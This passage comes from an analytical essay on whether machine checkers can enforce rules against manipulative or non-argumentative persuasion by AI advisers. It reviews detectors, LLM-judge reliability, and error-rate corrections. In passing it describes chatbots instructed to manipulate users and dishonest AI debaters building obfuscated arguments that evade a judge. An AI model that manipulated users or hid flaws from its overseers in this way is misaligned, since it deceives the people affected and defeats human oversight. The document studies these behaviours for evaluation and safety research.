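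The definitions also depend heavily on the labeller's judgement. An appeal to fear must stir up "excessive" negative emotions, and maligning a group includes blaming it "without sufficient justification". A professor of persuasion and a crowd-worker can read the same definition and set quite different thresholds for "excessive". The experts presumably also applied distinctions from their own research, which would make their labels differ even more from the laypeople's.

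Akbulut and colleagues take the experts' greater agreement with the judge as a sign that the judge has "captured a more stable, albeit conservative, representation" of the cues. A few messages seem too little evidence for this. An alpha of 0.15 is close to chance, and in a small sample the gap between 0.15 and -0.046 could easily be noise.

The disagreement also undermines the 57.3%, because if experts don't reproduce the laypeople's labels, a verdict that differs from those labels may not be a mistake. An auditor could ask the experts to settle each case, but would first need to know how well they agree with one another on these messages. Until then, there may be no ground truth for calculating accuracy.

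### What other detectors have managed

Work on detecting these techniques predates ChatGPT. In 2020, research teams in a competition called SemEval-2020 Task 11 had to find propaganda in news articles and name the technique, such as loaded language or an appeal to fear. Researchers later turned to conversations, where the same sentence can be a threat or a joke depending on what came before it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MentalManip*, assembled 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. To find candidates, they had GPT-4 search a large collection of film dialogue for manipulation. They inspected 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged 914 to be false alarms, a precision of about 34%. The models often mistook profanity and general nastiness for manipulation. In a later test on 899 dialogues that all the annotators considered innocent, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 312 and the much smaller Llama-2-13B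 flagged 879.

The overall accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because about 69% of the dialogues were manipulative and a program that flagged every one would have scored about 69%. A version of Llama-2-13B that Wang and colleagues trained on their own data reached 76.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo, given no examples, reached 65.7%.

Those models are long out of date, but newer ones don't remove the difficulty of labelling. Three annotators from a pool of 17 college students read each dialogue. Their agreement on whether it contained manipulation was 0.596 on Fleiss' kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. All three agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 72.4% on those dialogues, but 67.2% on all 4,000 using the majority label. Reporting only the unanimous cases is therefore likely to make a detector look better than it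 would in use.

Film characters also manipulate each other more theatrically than people do in life. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) therefore introduces a dataset from reality television, with several people in each conversation. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection via Data Augmentation* (2025) uses 5,000 dialogues from web videos, including their hesitations and interruptions. It too has a separate subset on which the annotators agreed fully. More natural material should make the results more relevant, but if anything, annotators may agree on it less, because scriptwriters want the audience to notice the manipulation.

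For chatbots, Akbulut and colleagues list several benchmarks, including DarkBench, which covers manipulative design patterns such as sneaking, sycophancy and tactics for keeping users talking. They object that a benchmark can't show whether manipulation succeeds, because that depends on a person changing their mind. This is a fair objection to using benchmarks to measure effects, but it matters much less for an output-level rule, which a message can break even if the reader ignores it.

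Several projects compared a language-model judge with people directly. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), trained annotators and a judge rate conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. *CogManip* (2026) compares total manipulation scores for 1,680 dialogues. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares narrower judgements of whether a response commits one named violation from a written rubric. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), annotators classify what a model does with its original claim after a user disagrees, which is a similar labelling task although the paper isn't about manipulation.

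| Work | Question for the labeller | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | How manipulative, from 1 to 5? | Alpha 0.61 | Correlation 0.57 |
| *CogManip* | What total manipulation score? | Not comparable | Correlation 0.46 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Is this an instance of the named violation? | Kappa 0.76 | Kappa 0.71 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Which of four things happened to the claim? | Kappa 0.54 | Kappa 0.52 |

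The rows use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. But in the two rows that use kappa, the judge agrees with people almost as well as people agree with each other. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the question itself, and replacing the judge with a person would not remove it.

People and judges also seem to agree best when the question is narrow. In the study of user disagreement, two human coders reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether the model had explicitly apologised, which is a feature of the wording. The judge also sorted what had happened to the claim into four categories, and it matched the coders in only 44.9% of the cases where the coders agreed with each other. That rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the categories into two, keeping the claim or dropping it.

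Scores on a scale are harder to use in a rule. The two annotators in *The Hidden Puppet Master* gave the same rating to only 6 of 17 conversations. Their alpha is still 0.61 because, on an ordered scale, a 3 against a 4 counts as a small disagreement. In *CogManip*, some annotators used scores from 0 to 120, while most of the judge's scores were between 20 and 40, so the researchers rescaled everyone's scores to the same mean and spread before calculating the correlation. That is reasonable for ranking dialogues, but a rule needs a threshold, and rescaling removes the disagreement about how much manipulation there is overall. Even after rescaling, the correlation was 0.46, so the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ones. The researchers call this strong evidence of consistency and cite a tiny p-value, but with 1,680 dialogues that shows only that the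 correlation isn't zero.

A judge that is weak on single conversations can still be useful for comparing groups of them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, the judge's average rating for pursuing a hidden incentive was 2.17 out of 5 when the model had instructions to manipulate and 1.17 when it didn't. That difference is useful to a researcher, but it isn't enough for a company to decide which individual messages to block.

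### The warning that might be true

Training labellers better would fix some of these problems, but most of the eight cues also depend on facts outside the message. The table paraphrases Akbulut and colleagues' definitions and adds what someone would need to know to apply them sensibly.

| Cue | Definition in brief | What the labeller needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Stirring up excessive emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers | How great the danger is |
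| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing a time limit or shortage | Whether the limit is real |
| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | How likely the reward is |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad qualities, or blaming it unfairly | Who was responsible |
| Doubt in environment | Undermining confidence in what other people or institutions say | Whether they deserve confidence |
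| Doubt in perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory | Whether the person was mistaken |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel they have acted badly, or will by doing nothing | What the reader did, and how they will take it |
| Social conformity pressure | Creating pressure to follow a group's norms | What the reader will take as pressure |

Some definitions have no exception for innocent cases. An adviser who correctly tells a saver that a newspaper misprinted a return is raising questions about the validity of information in the media, which counts as a cue if the definition is read literally.

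A bias checker should examine two sentences in the adviser's message to the saver: "Most people your age have already switched. If you wait, you could lose your savings."

Suppose first that the adviser sends the same warning to two savers. One has an ordinary fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies. There is almost no chance that she will lose her savings by waiting a few weeks, so the warning exaggerates the danger and is an appeal to fear. The other saver's fund has lent nearly everything to a single property developer that is about to go bankrupt. For him the warning is accurate, and an adviser who left it out would be failing him. A checker that is given only the text must reach the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong about one of them.

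This problem concerns the savers' money, so knowing their psychology would not solve it. To apply the bias rule, the checker needs the same records a truth checker needs, and it must also judge how much each fact matters. Claude's constitution allows an emotional appeal only if it is both accurate and relevant, and relevance depends on the person's circumstances. A temporary fall in a fund's value matters a lot to someone who retires in the spring and much less to someone who is 25.

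"Most people your age have already switched" is harder still to judge, because it could be true and still be social pressure. What other people do is sometimes good evidence, for example when the saver is 49 and a tax rule makes switching cheaper before the age of 50. A patient who asks what most people in her position choose also deserves an answer. But here the adviser gives no reason why others switched, and the sentence comes just before a frightening warning. It probably works by making the saver feel left behind, but this is hard to confirm because whether the sentence creates pressure depends on how somebody reads it.

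A developer could avoid the need for a model of the audience by writing a rule about wording, which might forbid any mention of what the reader's peers do unless the reader has asked. A program could check that quite reliably. But the rule would block the useful sentence about the tax rule, and a writer could get around it by replacing "most people your age" with "you don't want to be the last to move". The false alarms that Wang and colleagues found have a similar cause, since profanity is easy to spot but only loosely connected with manipulation.

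### Manipulation and explanation

Stuart Armstrong doubts that there is a boundary between manipulating somebody and informing them. The definitions so far rely on the assumption that there is one and that the labeller only needs to find it. In a forum post, *How much can value learning be disentangled?*, Armstrong replies to a correspondent who had assumed that there is some "non-terrible way (in principle)" to specify manipulation.

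Armstrong imagines an entirely well-meaning AI that wants to tell a person something important. It will simplify, leave out details, emphasise whatever helps the person understand, and play down whatever would confuse them. A skilful manipulator does the same things. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because someone can manipulate a person using only true statements, or even the whole truth if they choose the order. According to Armstrong, the only difference seems to be whether the person understands the situation better at the end, which is hard to measure. Rewarding an AI for producing understanding also gives it a reason to aim for a particular state of mind in us, which is uncomfortably close to what we wanted to prevent.

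If Armstrong is right, a checker can't fully apply the bias rule without some view of what counts as a good understanding, which requires a model of people and what matters to them. Commenters on his post test this claim in several ways.

One commenter objects that teachers measure understanding all the time. Armstrong answers that some religious groups regard secular education as indoctrination, so we draw on some of our own values when we call it education. His answer seems right as far as it goes. An exam can show that a pupil understands evolution, but it wouldn't satisfy parents who think the lesson manipulated her.

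Another commenter argues that better understanding isn't enough to rule out manipulation, and gives an example with two options of uncertain value, which can easily be adapted to funds. Suppose a saver expects fund A to return 10% and fund B to return 20%, while the true figures are 5% and about 6.7%. She would correctly choose B. An adviser who wants to sell A then shows her a long and accurate record of B's returns. She learns that B returns about 6.7%, still believes that A returns 10%, and chooses A. Everything the adviser told her was true and her beliefs are more accurate than before, but she is worse off. If the adviser did this on purpose, the commenter would call it manipulation.

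A checker looking for the eight cues would pass that message, since it contains no fear, guilt, urgency or peer pressure. The adviser manipulates the saver by leaving information out. To catch this, a checker would need a model of the audience in the full sense, one that includes what the saver already believed about fund A.

A more hopeful commenter points out that in computer security, a list of permitted items is usually safer than a list of forbidden ones. So defining explanation may be easier than listing every improper way of influencing someone, as the bias rule tries to do. Armstrong agrees that explanation can be defined, but isn't confident that anyone can define "explanation with no manipulation".

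The best reply to Armstrong's pessimism, in the same thread, is that he has shown only that naive attempts to specify manipulation fail, and that it is much harder to show that no specification exists. This is a good objection to his argument, but it doesn't give a developer anything to use. A later forum post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, still treats a robust, well-defined notion of manipulation as something its author would like to have.

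Armstrong thinks there is no boundary between manipulation and explanation, but that extreme manipulation does differ from explanation, so banning certain practices could help "(or maybe not)". The validation results at Google DeepMind fit this view. The judge and the professors agreed on the clear cases, but no two of them agreed much on the borderline ones. Vague definitions could produce the same pattern even if a sharp boundary exists, so the results don't prove his point.

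### A fixed standard in place of a prediction

A defender of output-level rules can accept most of this and reply that the checker needs only a fixed standard that outsiders can inspect, even if that standard doesn't match the true boundary.

The people who write a list of manipulative cues need a theory of how such cues affect readers. Once the list exists, a checker can compare messages with it without predicting what a message will do to a particular saver, and critics can read it and argue for changes. Speed limits work similarly. The people who set a limit have to consider drivers' reaction times and how badly a collision hurts a pedestrian, but a police officer can enforce it with a speed gun without predicting how quickly a particular driver would brake.

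Labellers only have to apply the same rule in the same way, which is a much weaker requirement than predicting an individual's reaction. *EUDAIMONIA* suggests that they can. Six annotators, working in pairs, checked 90 responses for named violations. Paired annotators gave the same label 88.9% of the time, and the judge matched individual annotators 86.7% of the time.

A checker without an explicit model of the audience still relies on one implied by its definitions and labels. An annotator who decides that a warning is "excessive" is using her own idea of how frightened a sensible person should be, and a judge that learns from her examples picks up the same idea. The implied audience is then roughly an average of the people who labelled the data. For *MentalManip*, these were 17 college students, 14 of them women, all native or fluent speakers of English. Wang and colleagues found no notable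 gender differences in agreement, but they acknowledge that the choice of annotators could introduce significant bias. For example, a retired saver might well see pressure where a student sees friendly advice, or the reverse.

People in different cultures may also disagree about what bypasses a person's reason. An appeal to what one's family or community expects could look like pressure in one country and a relevant consideration in another. Akbulut and colleagues' experiments support this indirectly. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons of how often people changed their beliefs or acted. These comparisons pooled all participants, including those who had only read flip cards, so they show that the populations respond differently to one-sided material in general. They don't show that Indian and British annotators would label the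 cues differently, though the annotators probably wouldn't always agree.

A company can respond by writing separate standards for different places, or by choosing one and saying so. Either is defensible, and publishing the standard at least makes the choice visible. But when a language model applies the standard, the published definitions are only part of it. If the challenge set consisted entirely of responses that the earlier judge had flagged, then the updated judge passed at least 18% of them, even though only the judge had changed. To keep the standard fixed, a company has to freeze the judge as well as the definitions. Outsiders can inspect the definitions much more easily than they can inspect how a model interprets the word "excessive".

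The speed limit comparison also makes the bias rule look easier to check than it is. A speed gun measures the quantity the law limits, with a small, known error, whereas a judge of manipulative cues estimates how people would label a message, and those people disagree on the difficult messages.

### Do the cues change minds?

Such a standard would be easier to defend if the listed cues were the ones that influence people, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the public-policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with a cue, but participants were not significantly more likely to change their views, sign a petition or donate than under non-explicit steering. The odds that a participant switched sides were 2.10 times those of the flip-card group under explicit steering and 1.83 times under non-explicit steering. In finance and health, however, explicit steering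 had a significantly larger effect on some measures of belief.

Individual cues also differed. Othering and doubt about one's environment went with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt went with less. Akbulut and colleagues present these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The direction of cause is also unclear, since the model may have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, this evidence gives a developer no good reason to expect that removing every appeal to fear from a system's messages would make it less persuasive.

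The bias rule still has a purpose. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful whether or not it works, because it fails to respect a person's ability to reason. Labels may also help people who see them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that labels 17 manipulative tactics during the conversation, highlights the wording, and names the hidden incentive it may serve. In an experiment with 488 people who sought advice from a manipulative chatbot, those who saw these disclosures shifted their beliefs towards the chatbot's goal 78% less than those who didn't.

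A reader can disagree with the label on a highlighted phrase, so a detector may be useful here even if it isn't accurate enough to certify anything. But Smith and colleagues gave every participant a manipulative chatbot, and the interface also included a general warning that the chatbot might be manipulative. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the protection came from correctly labelled tactics. It also can't show what incorrect labels would do. They might, for example, lead the saver with the failing property fund to dismiss an accurate warning.

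## Can a machine tell whether a message persuades by argument alone?

The argument rule allows one way of persuading people and forbids all others. To apply it, a checker has to do four things:

1. Find the message's premises and its conclusion.
2. Supply the premises that the writer left unstated.
3. Decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, or at least support it well.
4. Establish that nothing else in the wording helps to persuade the reader.

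Most of the research concerns whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. But the answer often depends on which unstated premises the checker has supplied, and even a message that contains a perfect argument can also use other kinds of persuasion.

### The fund message as an argument

Written out as an argument, the adviser's message to the saver looks like this:

- The index fund returned 8% last year.
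- The saver's fund returned 5% last year.
- Most people of the saver's age have already switched.
- If the saver waits, they could lose their savings.
- Therefore, the saver should switch this week.

The word "So" made the conclusion easy to find. If the adviser had left out the last sentence and let the saver infer the conclusion, the checker would have had to decide whether the message argued for anything.

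As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. It needs further premises, such as:

- The fund that did better last year will probably do better in the coming years.
- The index fund is no riskier for this saver, and the cost of switching won't cancel the gain.
- The people who switched had good reasons, which also apply to the saver.
- The danger comes from the saver's present fund, and switching this week avoids it while switching next month might not.

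A strict checker adds none of these premises and fails the message, while a charitable one adds them all, then finds the conclusion reasonable and passes it. Neither makes a logical error. The premise about last year's winner is doubtful, and a truth checker might well reject it, but only if someone has first listed it.

A checker that fills in an argument's unstated premises needs a limit on what it can add. Adding "If everything above is true, so is the conclusion" would make any argument logically valid, including "The moon is full, so you should switch this week." But the checker has to allow some unstated premises. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" leaves out that the listener is going outside and would rather stay dry, and nobody would call it manipulative.

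A sensible compromise is to add only the unstated claims that the writer evidently relied on, but people disagree about which claims those are. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the slogan "Are you for America? Vote for me!" One reader may hear an implied claim that everyone else is against America, which makes the slogan a false dilemma, while another may not.

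The standard for a good argument also varies. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. Taken literally, that definition makes both the umbrella advice and the fund message fallacies. The philosopher Douglas Walton uses a looser standard. He catalogued common patterns of everyday reasoning, called argumentation schemes, and gave each a set of critical questions. An appeal to expert opinion, for example, is acceptable if the person is a genuine expert speaking about their own field. This standard suits advice much better than entailment, but a checker often can't answer the critical questions from the text.

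### Fallacy detectors recognise patterns

A checker can look for known errors of reasoning instead of reconstructing the whole argument. For *Logical Fallacy Detection*, Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022) collected 2,449 examples of 13 fallacies, mostly from quiz websites for students, in a dataset called LOGIC. They scored models by F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100% only if both do. The best existing model they trained on the data scored 53%. A version that replaced repeated phrases with placeholders, to bring out the form of the argument, scored 59%. This version scored only 27% on examples from news articles about climate change.

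Those models are long out of date, but one result is still relevant to the fund message. The placeholder model caught 97% of the arguments that appeal to what most people do or think, and Jin and colleagues suggest that it recognized them by numbers and words for a majority. It would recognize "most people your age" in the fund message the same way. LOGIC contains only fallacies, though, so it can't show how often a detector would flag a good argument that mentions a majority.

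Helwe and colleagues also set out to measure human performance. They discarded the existing labels on 200 texts from earlier collections and relabeled the texts, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. For 65 passages they accepted more than one label. One example resembles the adviser's reasoning about returns: a candidate won the last New Hampshire primary, so he will win the next one. This could be false causality or an oversimplification, since winning once does bring some advantage.

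Four other people then annotated 20 of the texts. Their average F1 was 0.75 for deciding whether a passage was fallacious, 0.35 for choosing one of three broad families of fallacy, and 0.19 for naming the exact fallacy. GPT-3.5, the best of the models, scored 0.63, 0.20 and 0.14 on the full set. It is encouraging that people did best on the first question, because the argument rule depends mainly on it, but random labels already scored 0.44 there. Helwe and colleagues warn against using such models to flag a text as fallacious unless a person checks the result.

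Newer models have improved at naming fallacies. In *Beyond Logical Forms* (Papadopulos, Alam and Da San Martino, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini named the right fallacy in 74.2% of the LOGIC test cases when given descriptions of typical fallacious patterns and similar worked examples, compared with 61.7% when given only a list of fallacy names. Some of the remaining errors reflect real ambiguity. When the model could offer five patterns for each argument, its first choice belonged to the right fallacy 66.7% of the time, but at least one of the five did 88.5% of the time.

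None of this shows that a detector can tell a bad argument from a good one of the same kind. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, found that the usual benchmarks hardly test this ability. In a sample of 183 supposedly fallacy-free texts from four benchmarks, annotators found only three good arguments that used the same scheme as one of the fallacies. The rest included off-topic remarks, bare opinions and arguments of different kinds. A detector can correctly label such texts as fallacy-free just because they don't resemble a fallacy.

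Singh and colleagues therefore had a language model write the missing arguments, which were meant to be fallacy-free counterparts to fallacious comments. If a comment cited a talk-show host on climate change, its counterpart might cite a named climatologist. A classifier trained on news comments flagged 16.6% of its benchmark's own fallacy-free texts as fallacious, but 58.9% of the new arguments. Three people checked a sample of 56 new arguments on the same topics and confirmed 53 as valid, but the classifier had flagged 30 of those 53.

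To test whether the machine-written arguments were simply strange, Singh and colleagues had the same model write arguments on the same subjects using a different scheme. The classifier gave these the label of the original fallacy only 0.4% of the time. In 85.9% of cases it gave them the label of the fallacy that matched their new scheme. It had learned to recognise the kind of argument, but not whether the argument was good.

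Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, showed a weaker version of the same problem. It flagged 24.1% of the benchmark's fallacy-free texts and 37.6% of the new arguments. But when the prompt asked only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it contained, the model flagged the new arguments less often than the benchmark's texts. A company could therefore change its false alarm rate considerably by rewording the prompt. Singh and colleagues also caution that rates on purpose-built arguments don't predict the rates in ordinary use.

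A good explanation from the adviser of why most people in the saver's position have switched uses the same argument scheme as the bare remark that they have, so a detector that responds to the scheme penalises both. A detector can also miss real fallacies. When the trained classifier misclassified a fallacious comment, it usually labelled the comment fallacy-free.

### Translating the message into logic

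A proof program can settle whether a conclusion follows from its premises, provided that somebody first translates them into formulas. Let *B(x, y)* mean that fund *x* returned more than fund *y* last year, *N(x, y)* that *x* will return more than *y* next year, and *W* that the saver should switch. With *i* for the index fund and *s* for the saver's fund, a charitable translation of part of the message is:

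$$B(i,s),\quad \forall x\,\forall y\,\big(B(x,y)\rightarrow N(x,y)\big),\quad N(i,s)\rightarrow W\ \ \vdash\ \ W$$

The symbol ⊢ means that the formula on its right can be proved from those on its left. The middle premise states that whichever fund did better last year will do better next year. The conclusion can be proved in two steps with this premise, but can't be proved without it. A correctly built prover handles both versions correctly, but it can't determine whether the premise belongs there. The translation also omits "this week", so the prover would approve a message whose deadline has no support.

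Language models now translate arguments into logic. *Prove What You Can* (2026) splits a model's reasoning into a series of small problems, each with its own premises and conclusion. A translation module turns each problem into first-order logic, the language of the formula above, and a program called Prover9 looks for a proof. If the translation fails or Prover9 finds no proof, the system leaves the step out and doesn't count it as an error, which is sensible because the mistake may be in the translation and not the reasoning. But a company must then either block the messages whose arguments remain unproved or send them unchecked, the same choice it faces when a truth checker abstains.

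Translating an argument into logical form can also remove the flaw the checker is meant to detect. Papadopulos and colleagues give an example in which a teaching assistant suggests a few extra points for students who completed a hard assignment. The professor replies that giving everyone a perfect score for no reason would stop students from working. Four models were told to reduce this exchange to its logical form and name the fallacy, and they produced four different forms and named four different fallacies. Llama 3.3's form left out the assistant's suggestion, so it no longer showed that the professor had exaggerated it.

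*SymDiag* (2026) tries to separate faulty reasoning from faulty translation. Its system produces a formal translation and a critical restatement of each step, and flags the step if the two imply different things. This should catch careless slips. It is less likely to catch an unstated premise that both versions add because it seems obvious, and these are the premises that matter most in persuasive messages.

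A reliable prover can easily make the whole pipeline seem more reliable than it is. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, argues that a formal proof checker such as Lean keeps its guarantee even when a language model proposes the proofs, whereas a learned judge offers only a probability of being right. It cites a system that solved 95.08% of miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems, with Lean certifying every accepted step. But the problems in miniF2F are already in formal language. An adviser's message must first be translated into it, and the guarantee doesn't cover that translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar gap in checking software and says its workflow should not count as end-to-end verification, partly because the translations are not all formally attested.

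Some commercial systems apply translation to a narrower task. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with rules translated from a customer's documents, such as a refund policy. People can review the translated rules once and reuse them for many conversations. A refund policy also states most of its conditions, because its authors expected disputes. The adviser's messages contain new premises each time, and nobody has written down the premises they leave unstated.

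Anyone assessing such a checker for persuasive messages would need to know how often it approves an argument whose original wording doesn't support the conclusion. The prover can't measure this, so people have to compare the verdicts with the messages, and they must first agree on how charitably to read them.

### Scoring how good an argument is

Most advice offers support rather than proof, so a developer might skip the logic and ask a judge model to score each argument. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such scores are. Four judge models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used a 1-to-6 scale to score argumentative essays by American school pupils. The researchers then altered the essays in ways that shouldn't affect their quality and counted how often each judge gave the expected score.

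| Change to the essay | Expected score given, average of four judges |
|---|---|
| None (the same essay submitted again) | 37.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% |
| Longer version | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% |
| Three changes of spacing or indentation | 35%, 40% and 52.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that changing an essay's layout affects the judges' scores more than paraphrasing it does. The results for unchanged essays make this hard to accept. If judges match the expected score less often on an identical essay than on a paraphrased one, chance could explain most of the differences in the table. Each test also used only ten essays, so one essay changes a judge's result by ten percentage points.

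Unstable scores are a problem for a rule. On resubmitted essays, the judges' average error was between 0.4 and 1.1 points. If a company blocks every argument that scores below 4, the same message could pass or fail on different days if its score is near the threshold.

Judges may be more consistent when they answer a yes-or-no question. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse of AI, they gave the expected answer on 83% of resubmitted responses and 57.5% of paraphrased ones. This suggests that rewording did matter there, although these tests were also small. A writer that can try several wordings of the same weak argument might eventually find one that passes.

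### Arguments too long to check

The fund message has only four premises, so an inspector can examine all of them. If the adviser instead sent a 200-step calculation of the saver's retirement income with an error in one step, an inspector with time to check ten steps at random would have a 5% chance of picking the step with the error.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder version of this problem in 2020 while studying debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. The hope was that the honest debater could refute any false conclusion by pointing out the false step it must rest on. But a dishonest debater can build a long argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side can feasibly find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may have good independent reasons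 to think the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. If each of 200 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that every step is right is only about 13%. But a sound 200-step argument could look the same as a flawed one to a judge who examines one step at a time. Cross-examination may not help either, because the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is.

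Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial remedy in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other assigns each a probability instead of having to find the false one. They prove that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Roughly, these assumptions require that the conclusion not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. An argument with a single fatal error hidden among 200 steps may not meet that requirement. The result also concerns two systems trained to oppose each other, whereas a checker usually receives a finished message and cannot question anyone about it.

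A company could limit arguments to a length that a person can check. This would probably do little harm to everyday advice, but it would prevent the system from giving long, correct arguments, which is where its help might be most valuable.

### Showing that nothing else persuades

Even if a checker overcomes all these difficulties and finds a sound argument in a message, it has shown only that the message contains an argument. The rule requires the message to persuade by argument alone, so the checker must also show that the message doesn't persuade in any other way. A list of arguments can't prove that, however long or accurate it is.

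With a short message, the checker could try to show that every word belongs to the argument, but this wouldn't rule out pressure, because a premise can also put pressure on the reader. Each sentence of the fund message is a premise or the conclusion. "Most people your age have already switched" is a premise, but it may also make the saver feel left behind.

Wording can also affect how well people reason about the same argument. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had language models add emotional language to fallacious arguments while keeping the premises and conclusion. In a preliminary check, the rewording preserved the reasoning in 89% of cases. The researchers then chose the models and techniques that best preserved it, and asked people to identify the fallacy in 200 original arguments and 800 reworded ones.

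People's F1 score was 0.563 on the original arguments and about 14.5% lower, in relative terms, on the reworded versions. Loaded words reduced performance the most for three of the four models, although they added the least text. A checker that reduced each argument to its premises and conclusion would often have produced the same list before and after the rewording, and so missed what made the flaw harder to see. However, the reworded arguments were only very slightly more convincing. Most people found both versions unconvincing, perhaps because the arguments were simple textbook examples.

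A separate detector for emotional language could cover part of this gap, but it would have the same problems as the bias rule. *ArgBench* (2026) reports that emotional language causes errors in models that classify fallacies, and that two of the models labelled appeals to emotion as other fallacies.

Proving that a word has no persuasive effect would require knowing how readers respond with and without it. Checking whether a message persuades by argument "alone" therefore raises the question about effects that output-level rules were meant to avoid. A developer can replace that question with a rule about form, for example by allowing only numbered premises and a conclusion, written in an approved plain vocabulary. A program could enforce this rule exactly, but the writer could still mislead the saver by leaving out premises, as the adviser selling fund A did.

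## What do a checker's error rates leave of a claim of compliance?

A program can enforce a rule about numbered premises without error, but learned checkers for the truth, bias and argument rules all make mistakes. A company that bases a claim of compliance on such a checker has to allow for those mistakes, which is difficult when violations are rare, even if the checker is quite accurate.

Suppose the company behind the fund adviser sends a million messages a day, and 0.5% of them break the bias rule. Its checker has a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.95. On an average day, the results are:

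| | Breaks the rule | Obeys the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 4,700 | 49,750 | 54,450 |
| Checker passes it | 300 | 945,250 | 945,550 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The checker is right about 95% of the messages, yet under 9% of its flags are right.

The checker is still useful as a filter. If the company blocks every flagged message, the share of violations among the messages that savers receive falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,150. This would also block 49,750 harmless messages, which may be acceptable if the adviser can write replacements. Having people review the flags is less practical, because at a minute each it would take over 900 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than 110 people. The company could raise the threshold for flagging a message, and some statistical methods provide a guarantee for that choice, but a higher threshold lets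 more violations through.

Telling outsiders how well the adviser complies is harder. The company could accurately report that its checker flagged 5.4% of messages, but that is more than ten times the true violation rate. Only 0.03% of delivered messages break the rule, but the company could say so only if it knew that the checker had missed 300 violations. If the checker's sensitivity were 0.70, it would miss 1,500, and the daily number of flags would fall by only about 2%, too little for anyone to notice from the flags alone.

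### From flags to violations

If the company knows its checker's error rates, it can work backwards from the flags. Let *f* be the share of messages that the checker flags and *v* the share that really break the rule. Flags come from violations that the checker catches and from compliant messages that it flags by mistake:

$$f = v\cdot\text{sensitivity} + (1-v)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for *v* gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

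$$v = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, the formula gives (0.05445 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005, which is the correct 0.5%.

But suppose the company believes that the specificity is 0.94 when it is really 0.95. The top of the fraction becomes −0.00555, and the estimated violation rate is an impossible −0.6%. If the company believes that the specificity is 0.96, the estimate is 1.6%, more than three times the true rate. An error of 0.01 in the specificity changes the expected number of false alarms by 9,950 a day, nearly twice the 5,000 actual violations. The sensitivity matters much less here. Using 0.84 instead of 0.94 raises the estimate only from 0.5% to 0.56%.

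A company that gets a negative estimate will probably report it as zero. Readers may take the zero as good news, but it could mean that the company has underestimated its checker's specificity.

### Correcting a published rate

Akbulut and colleagues reported that Google DeepMind's judge of manipulative cues had an accuracy of 94.8%, a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 93.8%. If those figures pool all eight cues, they imply a specificity of about 95% on clear cases.

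Let *c* be the share of examples that contain the cue. The judge misses the cue in 0.062*c* of all examples and correctly flags it in 0.938*c*. Because 7.2% of its flags are wrong, its false alarms come to 0.938*c* × 0.072/0.928, or about 0.073*c*. Misses and false alarms together make up the 5.2% of examples that the judge gets wrong, so 0.135*c* = 0.052 and *c* is about 0.386. The false alarms are then 2.8% of all examples, or 4.6% of the examples without the cue, which gives a specificity of about 0.954.

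Akbulut and colleagues published only the raw share of responses that the judge flagged. The table adds rough corrections to those shares, using the Rogan-Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 0.938 and three different specificities.

| Responses | Flagged | Corrected, specificity 0.954 | Corrected, specificity 0.688 | Corrected, specificity 0.981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real participants, explicit steering | 30.3% | 28.8% | Below zero | 30.9% |
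| Real participants, non-explicit steering | 8.8% | 4.7% | Below zero | 7.5% |
| Simulated participants, control | 1.9% | Below zero | Below zero | 0% |

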